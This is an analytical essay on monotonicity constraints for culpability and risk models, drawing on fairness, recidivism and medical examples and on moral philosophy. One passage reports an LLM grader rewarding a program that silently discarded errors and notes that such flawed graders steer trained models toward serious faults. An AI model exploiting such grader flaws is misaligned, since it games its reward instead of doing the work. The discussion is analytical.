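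These rates count a tie as a violation, whereas the definition used for culpability permits ties. The published figures for the second prompt allow ties to be separated from reversals. Each claim scored either 1 or 0, so the average gap between paired claims equals the share ranked correctly minus the share reversed. The models ranked 598 of the 792 comparisons correctly, and the average gap of 0.754 means that correct rankings outnumbered reversals by about 597. So they reversed only about one comparison, and nearly all the other failures were ties or unusable answers. (The ordinary prompt allowed three scores, so the same calculation doesn't work for it.) Used as a classifier, such a grader almost never breaks an ordering that permits ties, but it is weaker as a source of rewards because a tie gives the model in training no more reward for the better-supported claim than for the other.

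Coarse scores are one cause of ties and contradictions, because answers of different quality often get the same score on a scale of 1 to 5. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that models gave to individual answers with the same models' choices between two answers. The scores and choices disagreed in 23.3% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o, both now old models. The paper's method has the model score each answer out of 100, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This cut the disagreements to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o.

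The same averaging could improve the two-stage design. Suppose grade 2 is the most likely grade of harm for two reports, at 60% probability each. If the remaining 40% is on grade 3 for one report and on grade 1 for the other, their average grades are 2.4 and 1.6, which a head that accepts fractions can tell apart.

Choices between pairs can also go in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No numerical score, monotone or not, can reproduce such a circle. GPT-4o's choices contained a circle or a set of inconsistent ties in 24.3% of groups of five answers. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 6.0% by showing each pair in both orders and combining the probabilities.

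Moral verdicts also depend on who tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, small edits to a dispute changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as the models' own inconsistency would produce. Retelling the dispute from a neutral first-person or third-person point of view changed 24.3%. The structure of the prompt mattered even more. Structured prompts that differed in whether they asked for the verdict or the explanation first, or in where they placed the instructions, produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Two defendants who did the same thing could therefore receive different verdicts because different officers wrote their reports.

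Some sensitivity to context is appropriate, though. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victim's suffering vividly or made the victim a relative. Most of the resulting shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the same changes produced average shifts of 8 to 12 points. These shifts are not necessarily errors, because whether someone may break the law more readily for their own child than for a stranger is a moral question.

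Vivid descriptions complicate any test of an ordering on harm. A report of a more serious injury is usually more vivid too, so a higher score might reflect the description instead of the injury. An auditor would have to vary severity and vividness separately, for instance by describing a broken leg in distressing detail and a fatal injury in one dry sentence.

When a grader provides the rewards, its mistakes also affect the model being trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that silently discarded every error. The grader praised this as defensive and gave the program 4 out of 5. In another case, a grader failed an agent for not flagging a stray fragment of punctuation. If a grader consistently penalises a serious fault less than a trivial one, training will push the model towards the serious fault.

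### Using the ordering as the training signal

Developers who use several grades as a reward usually combine them into one number, and this can impose comparisons that nobody intended. Suppose A recklessly did harm of degree 3, B recklessly did harm of degree 2, and C purposely did harm of degree 1. The moral orderings rank A above B but do not rank C against either. If recklessness counts as 2 and purpose as 3, adding harm and intent gives 5 for A and 4 for both B and C. The sum ranks B and C as equally culpable and A as worse than C, though nobody has decided how much additional harm should count the same as one step of intent.

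*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train language models without making such comparisons. The method generates several answers to a prompt, runs a set of checks on each, and records that one answer dominates another only when it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If all we know about A, B and C is that A ranks above B, training increases the total probability of the three complete rankings that put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB.

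If a, b and c are the scores of the three people, the method's probability model makes this total equal to

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The total does not depend on C's score. If a model gives A 0.58 and B 0.66, as the original culpability model does, the total is 48%. Training then pushes A's score up and B's down with equal force and puts no direct pressure on C's.

Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on programming and on following instructions, not on moral judgements. On short Python problems, 44.7% of the programs written by a small model trained with the method passed every test, compared with 42.5% when the reward was the share of tests passed. On instructions with several requirements, the corresponding scores were 61.3% and 57.1%. A simpler method that learned from each dominance pair separately scored 61.0% on the instructions but only 39.7% on the programs, so the benefit of combining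 the pairs varies with the task.

A culpability model could learn from the 268 pairs that the three orderings rank, while the other 228 would not push its scores either way. Someone would first have to write stories whose levels of harm, intent and duress are known, for example by varying one story at a time. Like a penalty, this training would encourage the model to follow the ordering without guaranteeing that it does. The model would also learn nothing from a group in which no case dominates another.

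Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, use "monotonicity" for a different property, which concerns how a model responds to new training data. If an annotator adds the judgement that A deserves more blame than B, we would expect retraining to raise A's score relative to B's. Bareilles and colleagues prove that many common methods of learning from such comparisons have this property in a limited sense. If the model has already reached a well-defined minimum of its training loss, adding the comparison with a very small weight cannot reduce A's score relative to B's.

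A's own score can still fall, as long as B's falls at least as much. In tests on six Llama models, a training step sometimes lowered the score of the answer that annotators preferred and sometimes raised the score of the one they rejected. As an exaggerated example, suppose A's score falls from 0.58 to 0.50 and B's from 0.66 to 0.55. The new comparison has reduced B's lead from 0.08 to 0.05, as the theorem guarantees. But B still scores higher than A despite having done less harm, so the model still violates the moral ordering. And if the court treats everyone above 0.6 as culpable, B no longer counts as culpable, although the annotator only compared B with A.

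## Can a classifier obey the ordering and still treat people wrongly?

A classifier can obey the ordering and still treat people wrongly, because a monotonicity constraint only prevents the score from moving the wrong way when one input changes and the others stay fixed. That input may still have no effect on the score, and the model may rank combinations of inputs badly or give a whole group lower scores on average. The ordering may also be about something other than what the model predicts.

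### A score that ignores harm

Suppose the court's model gives every accident 0.2, every negligent act 0.4, every reckless act 0.6 and every purposeful act 0.8, whatever the harm. A person who purposely breaks a window then scores the same as one who purposely kills. The model has no violations, because the definition permits ties.

Wang and Gupta's strict version of the definition forbids ties, but a rise of one millionth satisfies it. To make harm count for something, the designer has to choose a minimum slope m and require

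f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) + m × d for every x, every z and every d > 0.

This is easy to build in by adding m × z, where z is harm, to any monotone model g(x, z). The sum meets the condition because g never falls as harm rises, and m × z rises by m with every unit of harm. With m = 0.1, a reckless person must score at least 0.1 more at harm 3 than at harm 2.

A score between 0 and 1 limits how large such minimums can be. Seven steps separate the least culpable case in the example (a harmless accident under duress) from the most culpable (purposeful harm of degree 3 without duress). If every step must add at least 0.1, the minimums take up 0.7 of the range, and the verdicts determine only how the model uses the other 0.3. A minimum of 0.15 is impossible because seven steps would need a range of at least 1.05.

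Engineers can avoid the limit by imposing the minimum on the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper bound. But equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in the score. A step of 0.4 in log-odds raises a score of 0.50 to 0.60, but raises 0.95 only to 0.97.

Someone still has to choose m, because the ordering gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. Even if this minimum is large, the difference can disappear when the court turns scores into labels, since scores of 0.61 and 0.93 get the same label if the cut-off is 0.6.

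### Each input in order, but not the combination

Chen and Ye's models of reoffending show how a model can respond correctly to felonies and misdemeanours separately and still rank people badly when they have both. The counts cover juvenile charges, and Chen and Ye capped each count at three. Each value in the table is how much a juvenile record adds to the log-odds of reoffending within two years, compared with no such record. Both constrained models also obey individual monotonicity.

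| Juvenile charges | No constraint | Weak pairwise | Strong pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misdemeanour | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Two misdemeanours | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Three misdemeanours | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| One felony | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| One felony and one misdemeanour | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Two felonies | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Three felonies | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The unconstrained model lowers its prediction slightly for a second felony and again for a third. The weak constraint prevents these decreases, but one felony and one misdemeanour (0.50) still count for more than two felonies (0.37). For a defendant whose predicted risk would otherwise be 45%, the mixed record raises it to 57% and the two felonies only to 54%. Under the strong constraint, both records raise it to about 58%, with a very slightly larger increase for the two felonies.

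The weakly constrained model is additive, so the amount a charge adds depends only on how many charges of the same kind are already on the record. The first felony adds 0.33, the second 0.04 and the third nothing, while the first misdemeanour adds 0.17. For a person with one felony and no misdemeanours, a second felony charge therefore adds less than a first misdemeanour charge would. The weak constraint permits this because the person's felony and misdemeanour counts are already unequal.

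Chen and Ye prove that no additive model of the two counts can fix this once the effect of felonies levels off. Under the strong ordering, no additional misdemeanour can add more risk than any additional felony, so if one more felony adds no risk at some point, misdemeanours can never add any. An additive model would have to ignore misdemeanours or keep adding risk for every felony at a rate that the data do not support.

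Their solution was to let the two counts interact. In the strongly constrained model, a first misdemeanour adds 0.21 to a clean record, 0.18 after one felony and only 0.02 after two. (Another solution is to change the inputs to felonies and total charges, as described earlier. An additive model of those two inputs can level off and still obey the strong ordering, because the total already combines the counts.)

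The repaired model satisfies every ordering that Chen and Ye imposed. But three misdemeanours, which added only 0.20 in the weakly constrained model, now add 0.55, slightly more than two felonies (0.54). Two misdemeanours add 0.49, much more than one felony (0.35). Strong pairwise monotonicity permits this because it compares only records with the same number of charges. To rule it out, someone would have to decide how many misdemeanours are as bad as one felony.

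The repaired model's output also barely changes among people with long records. After three misdemeanours, a first felony adds 0.01 and further felonies add nothing. Chen and Ye capped the counts at three because too few cases had more, and warned that the monotone curves would otherwise become flat. Chen and Zhang show that most defendants in these records had no juvenile charges, so the values for two or three charges are uncertain in all three models.

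### Group averages that reverse the ordering

A model can favour the poorer of any two otherwise identical students and still give poorer students lower scores on average. Wang and Gupta imagine a college that scores applicants on their wealth and their weekly hours of extracurricular activities. Take these invented scores, with the share of each group in brackets:

| | Few hours | Many hours | Average |
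|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 30 (20%) | 70 (80%) | 62 |
| Poorer students | 40 (80%) | 80 (20%) | 48 |

At each level of activity, poorer students score 10 points more than richer ones. Richer students still average 14 points more overall, because far more of them have many hours of activities. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Wang and Gupta prove a limit on how bad it can get. Suppose that scores are never negative, and that no level of activity is more than C times as common among richer students as among poorer ones. Then

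average for richer students ≤ C × average for poorer students.

Many hours are four times as common among the richer students here (80% against 20%), so C = 4. The proof has two steps:

1. Give every richer student the score that a poorer student with the same hours would get. Monotonicity means that nobody's score falls, so the average goes from 62 to 72.
2. Replace the richer students' mix of hours with the poorer students' mix. Each share in the old mix was at most four times the share in the new one, so the old average was at most four times the new one, or 4 × 48 = 192.

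The bound of 192 is far above the actual 62, so it is nearly useless here. It is most informative when the groups differ only in wealth, because then C is 1 and the richer students cannot have the higher average.

The bound can be exact. In Wang and Gupta's example of the paradox, students in one category score 1.5 at two neighbouring levels of poverty, and everyone else at those levels scores 0. The category contains 90% of the less poor group and 10% of the poorer group, so their average scores are 1.35 and 0.15. C is 9, so the bound is 9 × 0.15 = 1.35, which equals the less poor group's average.

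Adding inputs tends to weaken the guarantee, because with more inputs, some combination of their values is more likely to be much more common in one group. Wang and Gupta think this is why their constraint narrowed the gaps between schools less with 28 inputs than with two. They also prove related bounds for yes-or-no classifiers, including one for the share of positive predictions among people whose true label is positive.

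Repairing a model can even widen a gap. Suppose the two poverty levels in Wang and Gupta's example had started with scores of 1.0 and 0.5, which break the ordering. The nearest monotone model raises both to 1.5, because it pools them with the much higher scores of still richer students. With the same shares of 90% and 10%, the gap between the two averages grows from 0.85 to 1.20. Wang and Gupta prove that the repair cannot widen the gap between the very richest and very poorest groups, because it never raises the richest group's scores or lowers the poorest group's. The gap therefore cannot widen when there are only two groups.

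The converse of the bound fails, because equal averages place no limit on violations. Wang and Gupta's example is a sports team choosing between men and women who have the same distribution of heights. Suppose the team accepts only the men above the median height and the women below it. It accepts half of each sex, so the group rates match and C is 1. But it takes only men among tall people and only women among short people, so no ordering by sex holds across heights.

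### Penalties that return through other inputs

Wang and Gupta warn that a seemingly neutral input can correlate closely with a sensitive one, and that their method works fully only if designers identify and constrain every relevant input. A small calculation shows how much of the method's effect one unconstrained input can undo.

Suppose a college trains an additive model on past scores in which assessors took 10 points off every poor applicant. Half the applicants are poor. District A is home to 90% of the poor applicants and 10% of the rich ones. Without a constraint, the model learns to take 10 points off for poverty and nothing for the district.

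The college now requires that poverty never lower the score. The best-fitting model that meets this requirement gives poverty no effect and takes 8 points off everyone in district A. Poor applicants lose 7.2 points on average and rich ones 0.8, so 6.4 points of the original 10-point gap remain. The model obeys the ordering, since two applicants who differ only in poverty get the same score. It also takes 8 points off rich applicants in district A, whom the assessors had not marked down.

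Removing poverty from the inputs would produce the same model. Cole and Williamson's method, which leaves out protected attributes, can therefore have the same problem.

In this example, the college would do better to train without the constraint and then delete the poverty term. That term accounts for the whole penalty and the district has no effect of its own, so deleting the term removes the gap. This works only if the model is additive and the assessors penalised poverty itself. If they had marked applicants down for their district, deleting the poverty term would change nothing.

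Wang and Gupta suggest turning each category into a yes-or-no input, so the college could also require that living in district A never lower the score. The classifier may then lower the score based on the applicant's school or surname instead. Full addresses, photographs and voice recordings have no natural order to impose, and Wang and Gupta acknowledge that their method does not apply to them directly.

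When a relevant input is missing, a model can penalise people unfairly through another input, even one the designer has constrained correctly. Suppose the model must reward extracurricular activities and never penalise poverty. Many poor students have less time for activities because they have paid jobs, but the model has no input for jobs. It gives them lower scores for doing fewer activities, and both orderings still hold. If hours of paid work were an input, the model could at least compare students who had the same amount of free time.

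### A rule about desert imposed on a prediction of risk

Chen and Ye defend the felony ordering as a matter of justice, but their model predicts reoffending. A person who committed a felony can deserve more punishment without being more likely to offend again. Official figures allow a rough test of Chen and Zhang's predictive argument that a more severe event strongly indicates future behaviour.

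The figures for North Carolina give it weak support. According to *Quick Facts* (2020), an official summary, 42% of felony probationers were rearrested, compared with 40% of misdemeanour probationers. In another group from the state, the rates were 40% and 35%. The felons in both groups had longer criminal records, which could explain some or all of the difference. The North Carolina Sentencing and Policy Advisory Commission's *Correctional Program Evaluation* (2024) describes prior arrests as a consistently strong predictor of reoffending.

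Felonies look worse when the data include people who went to prison. UNC School of Government's *A Look at the 2022 Sentencing Commission Recidivism Report* (2022) gives two-year rearrest rates of 49% for released prisoners and 37% for probationers. All the released prisoners in the Commission's 2024 sample had committed felonies, while most of the probationers had committed misdemeanours. But the groups also differed in criminal history, with prisoners averaging nine prior arrests and probationers five.

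Differences between types of crime are evidence against the broader idea that graver offences predict more reoffending. Prison Legal News' *Long term recidivism studies show high arrest rates* reports on former prisoners' arrests in their first year after release. Just over 50% of those convicted of property crimes were arrested, compared with 43% for drug crimes, 41% for public order crimes and 39% for violent crimes. These figures cover arrests of any kind, including for alleged parole violations, so a model that predicted only violent crime might need a different order.

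Chen and Ye's ordering concerns the effect of one more juvenile felony on an otherwise identical record, and none of these figures isolates that effect. They are compatible with a small effect in the expected direction, but they don't establish the ordering as a fact about risk. A designer who believes it is one should drop it if better data contradict it.

Imposing the wrong ordering could lead a judge to count the gravity of a crime twice. Suppose a designer required that the predicted risk of reoffending never be lower for a violent crime than for a property crime. If the two groups were the same size, a model trained on the first-year rates would pool them and predict about 45% for both, overstating the risk for violent offenders by about six percentage points. A judge who had already lengthened a sentence because the crime was violent might then lengthen it again because the score was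 high.

North Carolina judges the seriousness of an offence separately from the risk of reoffending. According to the North Carolina Sentencing and Policy Advisory Commission, the state classifies offences by seriousness, and a felon's sentence depends on that class and on the person's prior record. The state uses a separate tool to assess the risk of reoffending and to help decide how closely officers supervise the person. Ordering offences by seriousness makes sense for sentencing, but the risk tool should use that ordering only if there is evidence that more serious offences predict more reoffending.

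Such evidence also goes out of date. Markham (2026), in *News Roundup*, reports that rearrest rates in North Carolina are at their lowest in more than 20 years, and that probationers consistently do better than prisoners even after controlling for other factors. The remaining difference may come from unmeasured factors, but prison may also make people more likely to reoffend. If so, rearrest rates for people convicted of more serious crimes partly reflect their punishment, and a model trained on those rates would treat an effect of the sentence as a trait of the offender.

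### When treatment reverses the ordering

Medicine has a well-known case of the same mistake. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of death.

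The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017) adds in a keynote talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* stresses that their risk is lower only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would remove the treatment that had lowered their risk.

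On one of the project's data sets, the best neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. They could not tell what else the neural network had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnancy, which might also appear to protect patients if it led to more aggressive care.

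Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible additive model on records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. It learned the same pattern for asthma and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care.

A monotonicity constraint would stop asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but it would not recover the true risk. Suppose 11% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Under the same care, 20% of patients with asthma would die, but they receive intensive care and only 6% do. If one patient in ten has asthma and the model has no other inputs, the constrained model pools the two groups and predicts 10.5% for everyone. A hospital that admits only patients with a predicted risk above 15% would still send people with asthma home.

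To get people with asthma admitted, the designer would need a minimum slope large enough to raise their predicted risk above the cut-off. Doctors would have to estimate its size, because the records contain too few people with asthma who went without intensive care, and collecting such cases on purpose would be unethical, as Caruana points out.

In a model with more inputs, the effect of treatment could also move to another input, as the penalty for poverty moved to the district. The pneumonia records include wheezing, which is common in asthma. If the constraint prevents asthma from lowering the predicted risk, training may make wheezing lower it instead. Setting the asthma term to zero after training avoids this, because the other terms don't change. Constraining wheezing and chronic lung disease as well would help, but the effect could still move to inputs that nobody had thought to constrain.

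Whether the constraint improves the model depends on what the model is meant to predict. If a hospital wants to know how many of its patients will die under its present practice, the model should let asthma lower the prediction, because patients with asthma die less often under that practice. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs to know who would die if sent home, and its records do not contain that outcome.

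The reversed asthma effect also alerted the researchers to the problem, and building in the ordering would have hidden it. A designer can instead train an unconstrained model first and ask doctors to explain every curve that contradicts the expected ordering.

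## Does more harm always mean more culpability?

In the pneumonia and asthma case, which patients would die if they went home was a question of fact. No such fact settles whether more harm deserves more blame, so only moral argument can support or undermine that ordering. A designer might make the weak claim that, all else being equal, more harm never lowers culpability, or the strong claim that it always *raises* it. In the definition of monotonicity, the weak claim corresponds to ≥ between the two scores and the strong claim to >. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the strong claim.

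### Moral luck

Suppose two usually careful drivers put off a brake check, and their brakes fail. One car rolls to a stop on an empty road, and the other hits a child. Most people would blame the second driver more, yet neither driver controlled where the child was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses a similar pair of drivers to illustrate a conflict with the Control Principle, which says that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control.

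Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the conflict famous in the 1970s. Nagel pointed out that luck affects the results of our actions, the circumstances we face, our characters and the earlier causes of what we do. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret, and may want to make amends. Some philosophers think results seem to matter because we rightly expect the unlucky driver to feel worse, and mistake this expectation for a judgement that he is more to blame.

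If they are right, the culpability table's scores for accidents should not rise from 0.05 to 0.25 as harm increases, because causing more harm does not make a blameless accident any more blameworthy. No monotonicity constraint would catch this mistake. Michael Moore replies that if we accept that people should blame themselves more for causing greater harm, we have no good reason to deny moral luck. Hartman also argues, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, that luck can make a person more blameworthy.

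The weak claim is consistent with all of this. The Control Principle implies that the two drivers deserve equal blame, and ≥ permits equality. To refute the weak claim, someone would have to argue that the second driver deserves *less* blame because the child was there.

Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. A gunman who misses because his target trips is responsible for fewer things than one who kills his target, but he is equally blameworthy. Someone who agrees that results don't affect the degree of blame can still accept the weak claim, because blame stays constant as actual harm increases.

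The culpability model's intent input records whether a person acted on purpose, but not what the purpose was. If the score were simply flat in harm, a person who set out to break a window would score the same as one who set out to kill. Zimmerman's argument doesn't support that, because the two had different plans. The harm input records how things turned out, but it also stands in for what the person intended or risked. A designer who wants to exclude luck would need a separate input for the harm intended or risked. The score could rise with that input and stay flat in the harm that actually occurred.

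The weak constraint doesn't by itself keep predicted culpability constant as actual harm increases. If jurors blame people more for worse results, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to predict more culpability as harm increases, which the constraint allows. To prevent this, the designer would have to remove actual harm from the inputs, and even then other inputs might carry some of its effect.

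It is also hard to say where the Control Principle stops. Hartman describes two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, though only one is offered one. Nagel thought that if we discount everything outside a person's control, the area left for moral judgement shrinks to "an extensionless point". Zimmerman accepts much of this, and holds people equally blameworthy for what they would freely have done in other circumstances, which no case file records. A designer who stops the score from rising with harm because harm depends on luck has to explain why it may still rise with intent, which also depends partly on luck.

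### Two people who shoot

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis (1989) describes two people, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits, is guilty of murder and gets the maximum penalty, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis could find no difference between them in wickedness, in the danger they created, in what would deter them or in the threat they still pose.

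One defence of punishing successful attempts more heavily is that success suggests a more wholehearted attempt. Suppose half of all attempts are wholehearted and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest are half-hearted and succeed 40% of the time. Then two thirds of successful attempts are wholehearted, compared with a quarter of failed ones. Success is therefore evidence of wholeheartedness, but a third of successful attempts are still half-hearted. Lewis thought this far too rough a basis for punishment. He argued that we wouldn't accept heavier sentences based on age, even if older criminals turned out to be more wholehearted than younger ones.

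If a classifier has no input for how carefully a person aimed, it will learn to use harm as a partial substitute. Its score will then rise with harm even if the people who supplied the verdicts judged only the attempt. Recording the risk that the person took would make harm much less useful as evidence of carelessness.

Lewis then offered a better defence, which he also doubted. It starts with an openly random punishment and changes it one step at a time:

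1. A court sentences everyone who attempts murder to a risk of death equal to the risk they imposed. For an 80% risk, the criminal draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means death.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial instead of after it.
3. People who draw a long straw get a short prison sentence instead of going free.
4. A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
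5. The original crime replaces the re-enactment.

The last step is the existing practice. Lewis saw no difference in justice between one step and the next, so if the lottery with straws is just, our treatment of Dee and Dum is too. He suspected that neither is just but could not say why. Either way, Dee is no guiltier than Dum, just as someone who draws a short straw is no guiltier than someone who draws a long one. A model trained on prison sentences would learn who lost the lottery, so its output should not be called a culpability score.

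Lewis observes in a footnote that if the victim had an even chance of dying, the lottery could be reversed, with the heavier penalty when the victim lives. This would violate the weak claim for punishment, though not for guilt. It would also give an attacker a reason to kill a wounded victim. So even someone who thinks results don't affect guilt has a practical reason to want penalties that never fall as harm rises.

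### How the law grades attempts

American law is divided on the strong claim. At common law, an attempt was a misdemeanour even if the attempted crime was a felony. According to *§ 27.02 General Principles*, part of a legal treatise, an attempted felony is now a felony too, but typically a lesser one than the completed crime. The Model Penal Code instead gives most attempts the same grade as the completed offence. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, from the same treatise, attributes this to the Code's focus on people who have shown a propensity for dangerous crime, and Dum has shown that propensity as clearly as Dee.

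States that don't grade every attempt the same as the completed crime make different exceptions. According to the commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972), the state's code treated an attempt like the completed crime for sentencing, except in the case of murder, which had a special sentence. Under *N.Y. Penal Law Section 110.05*, by contrast, attempted first-degree murder is in the same class as first-degree murder, while attempts at most other crimes in that top class are in a lower one.

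The weak claim fits all these rules, because none of them grades a completed crime below the attempt. But requiring the score to rise by a minimum amount whenever harm occurred would contradict the Model Penal Code for most offences, Hawaii's rule for everything except murder, and New York's rule for first-degree murder.

### What moves blame and praise

Ordinary judgements mostly follow the strong claim, but whether results or intentions count for more depends on who is judging and whether they are giving blame or praise. *Which Matters More* reports online experiments with participants aged about 22 on average. Some read stories in which a person did or did not expect to cause harm, and harm did or did not follow, then rated the intention, the outcome and the blame the person deserved. Others rated praise in stories about helping.

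| Judgement | Participants | Weight of intention | Weight of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, six stories | 623 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Blame, two stories, as an outsider | 296 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Blame, two stories, as the victim | 296 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Praise, six stories | 628 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

A weight of 0.26 means that among people who gave the same rating for intention, an outcome rated one standard deviation worse went with blame 0.26 standard deviations higher. The weight is positive in every row, so harm always raised blame. Harm counted twice as much in the victim's row as in the first, so a model trained on victims' judgements would probably learn to increase blame much more steeply with harm than one trained on outsiders' judgements. A model that scores merit would learn to weight results slightly more than intentions.

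Severe harm also made intention matter less. In another experiment with 930 people, outsiders read two stories with either minor or severe outcomes. The weight of intention in the two stories was 0.46 and 0.61 when the outcome was minor, and 0.31 and 0.35 when it was severe. A monotone look-up table could represent this interaction, which an additive model could not.

How cases are presented may affect blame as much as what happens in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that people who compared two cases with different outcomes tended to blame both agents equally, but when each person saw only one case, those who saw the worse outcome assigned more blame. Nearly all of that difference arose because they also thought the agent had been more negligent. *Which Matters More* showed different outcomes to different people, so its outcome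 weights may partly reflect judgements about negligence.

A project can therefore get culpability ratings that stay flat as harm increases by showing annotators cases in pairs, and ratings that rise by showing them cases one at a time. Both results are consistent with the weak claim that more harm never means less culpability. Some experiments on the number of victims did find that people punished more harm less severely, but that doesn't show that they should.

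### Can a reason change sides?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy raises an objection that does apply to the weak claim. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its being funny is usually a reason to make it, but in some settings it is a reason not to. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of pleasure, which is often good but makes things worse when it is pleasure in someone else's pain. Dancy thinks any consideration can reverse direction in this way. If harm can, any constraint on it that is meant to hold "for every x" may be wrong for some x.

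*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticised a common way of arguing for such general claims. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) illustrates it with James Rachels's argument about euthanasia. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either. Kagan objected that this argument assumes a factor contributes the same amount in every case, when its effect may depend on the other factors present.

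The usual case for the harm ordering makes a similar leap. We see that a drunk driver who hits a person is more to blame than one who hits a tree, and extend the result to every combination of intent, duress and offence. But monotonicity assumes much less than Rachels did. It requires only that more harm never reduces culpability, so the size of the effect can depend on the context. In the culpability table, for example, the first step of harm adds much more for a purposeful act than for an accident.

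Brown's discussion includes a view with just such a change, inspired by Kant: it is better for a virtuous person to be happy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. With invented values, it might look like this:

| | Unhappy | Happy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | 4 | 10 |
| Vicious person | 0 | −5 |

No model that is monotone in happiness can reproduce both rows. If the blame for an attack depended on how much worse it made the world, this view would imply that attacking a vicious person becomes less blameworthy as the victim suffers more. Few people would accept that about private revenge, and the view alone doesn't imply it, because the value of an outcome is different from the blame for causing it. The example shows that a coherent morality can contain reversals, but not that blame can fall as harm rises.

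According to holism, any reason *could* count differently in some possible case, but some reasons may still count the same way in every case we actually meet. Garrett Cullity, in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, defends a weaker particularism in which some considerations change direction and others never do. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons. For instance, the fact that a remark is funny might matter only because people will enjoy it. Crisp thinks it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, always counts against an action. If any moral consideration always counts in the same direction, harm is a good candidate.

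Even Dancy's own account of context leaves most of the ordering intact. Holists distinguish several things that context can do to a reason, and each corresponds to a shape of the curve for harm:

| What context does | Effect on the curve | Does the weak claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the reason | Steeper | Yes |
| Weakens it | Shallower | Yes |
| Cancels it | Flat | Yes |
| Reverses it | Falling | No |

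People and language models differ in which parts of the context they respond to. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, people became most willing to break a rule when doing so would help someone close to them, while most of the models responded most to the benefits. Agreement with people on the plain dilemmas was also a poor guide to agreement on the effect of context. GPT-4o-mini matched the human majority on 65% of the plain dilemmas, but the shifts in its judgements when a close relationship was involved correlated only weakly with people's (0.28). A designer who checks a model only on plain cases therefore can't assume that context will affect its judgements as it affects ours.

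### Does refining the rule empty it?

One reply to the holist comes from W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which Wang and Gupta connected with monotonicity constraints. On Ross's view, certain features always count the same way, even when others outweigh them. This explains apparent exceptions in which something else outweighs the harm, but not cases in which the harm itself seems to reduce culpability.

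Defenders of general rules handle those cases by describing the relevant feature more precisely. A surgeon who amputates a leg does more bodily damage than one who amputates a toe, and may deserve praise if the operation saved the patient's life. On this view, the rule should be about harm that leaves the victim worse off overall, or harm without consent, rather than bodily damage. Several philosophers go further and combine every relevant circumstance into one large "whole reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that a reason that includes so many facts may seldom occur twice.

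The three orderings in the culpability example rank 268 of its 496 pairs of cases, or 54%. Adding a yes-or-no input with no required direction, such as whether the victim consented, lowers the share to 27%, because the orderings don't rank cases that differ on that input. Ten such inputs lower it to about 0.05%, so an auditor who looked only at past cases would hardly ever find two that the rule compares. But the auditor can still copy any case and change only the harm, so every refined rule can be tested on every case where it applies.

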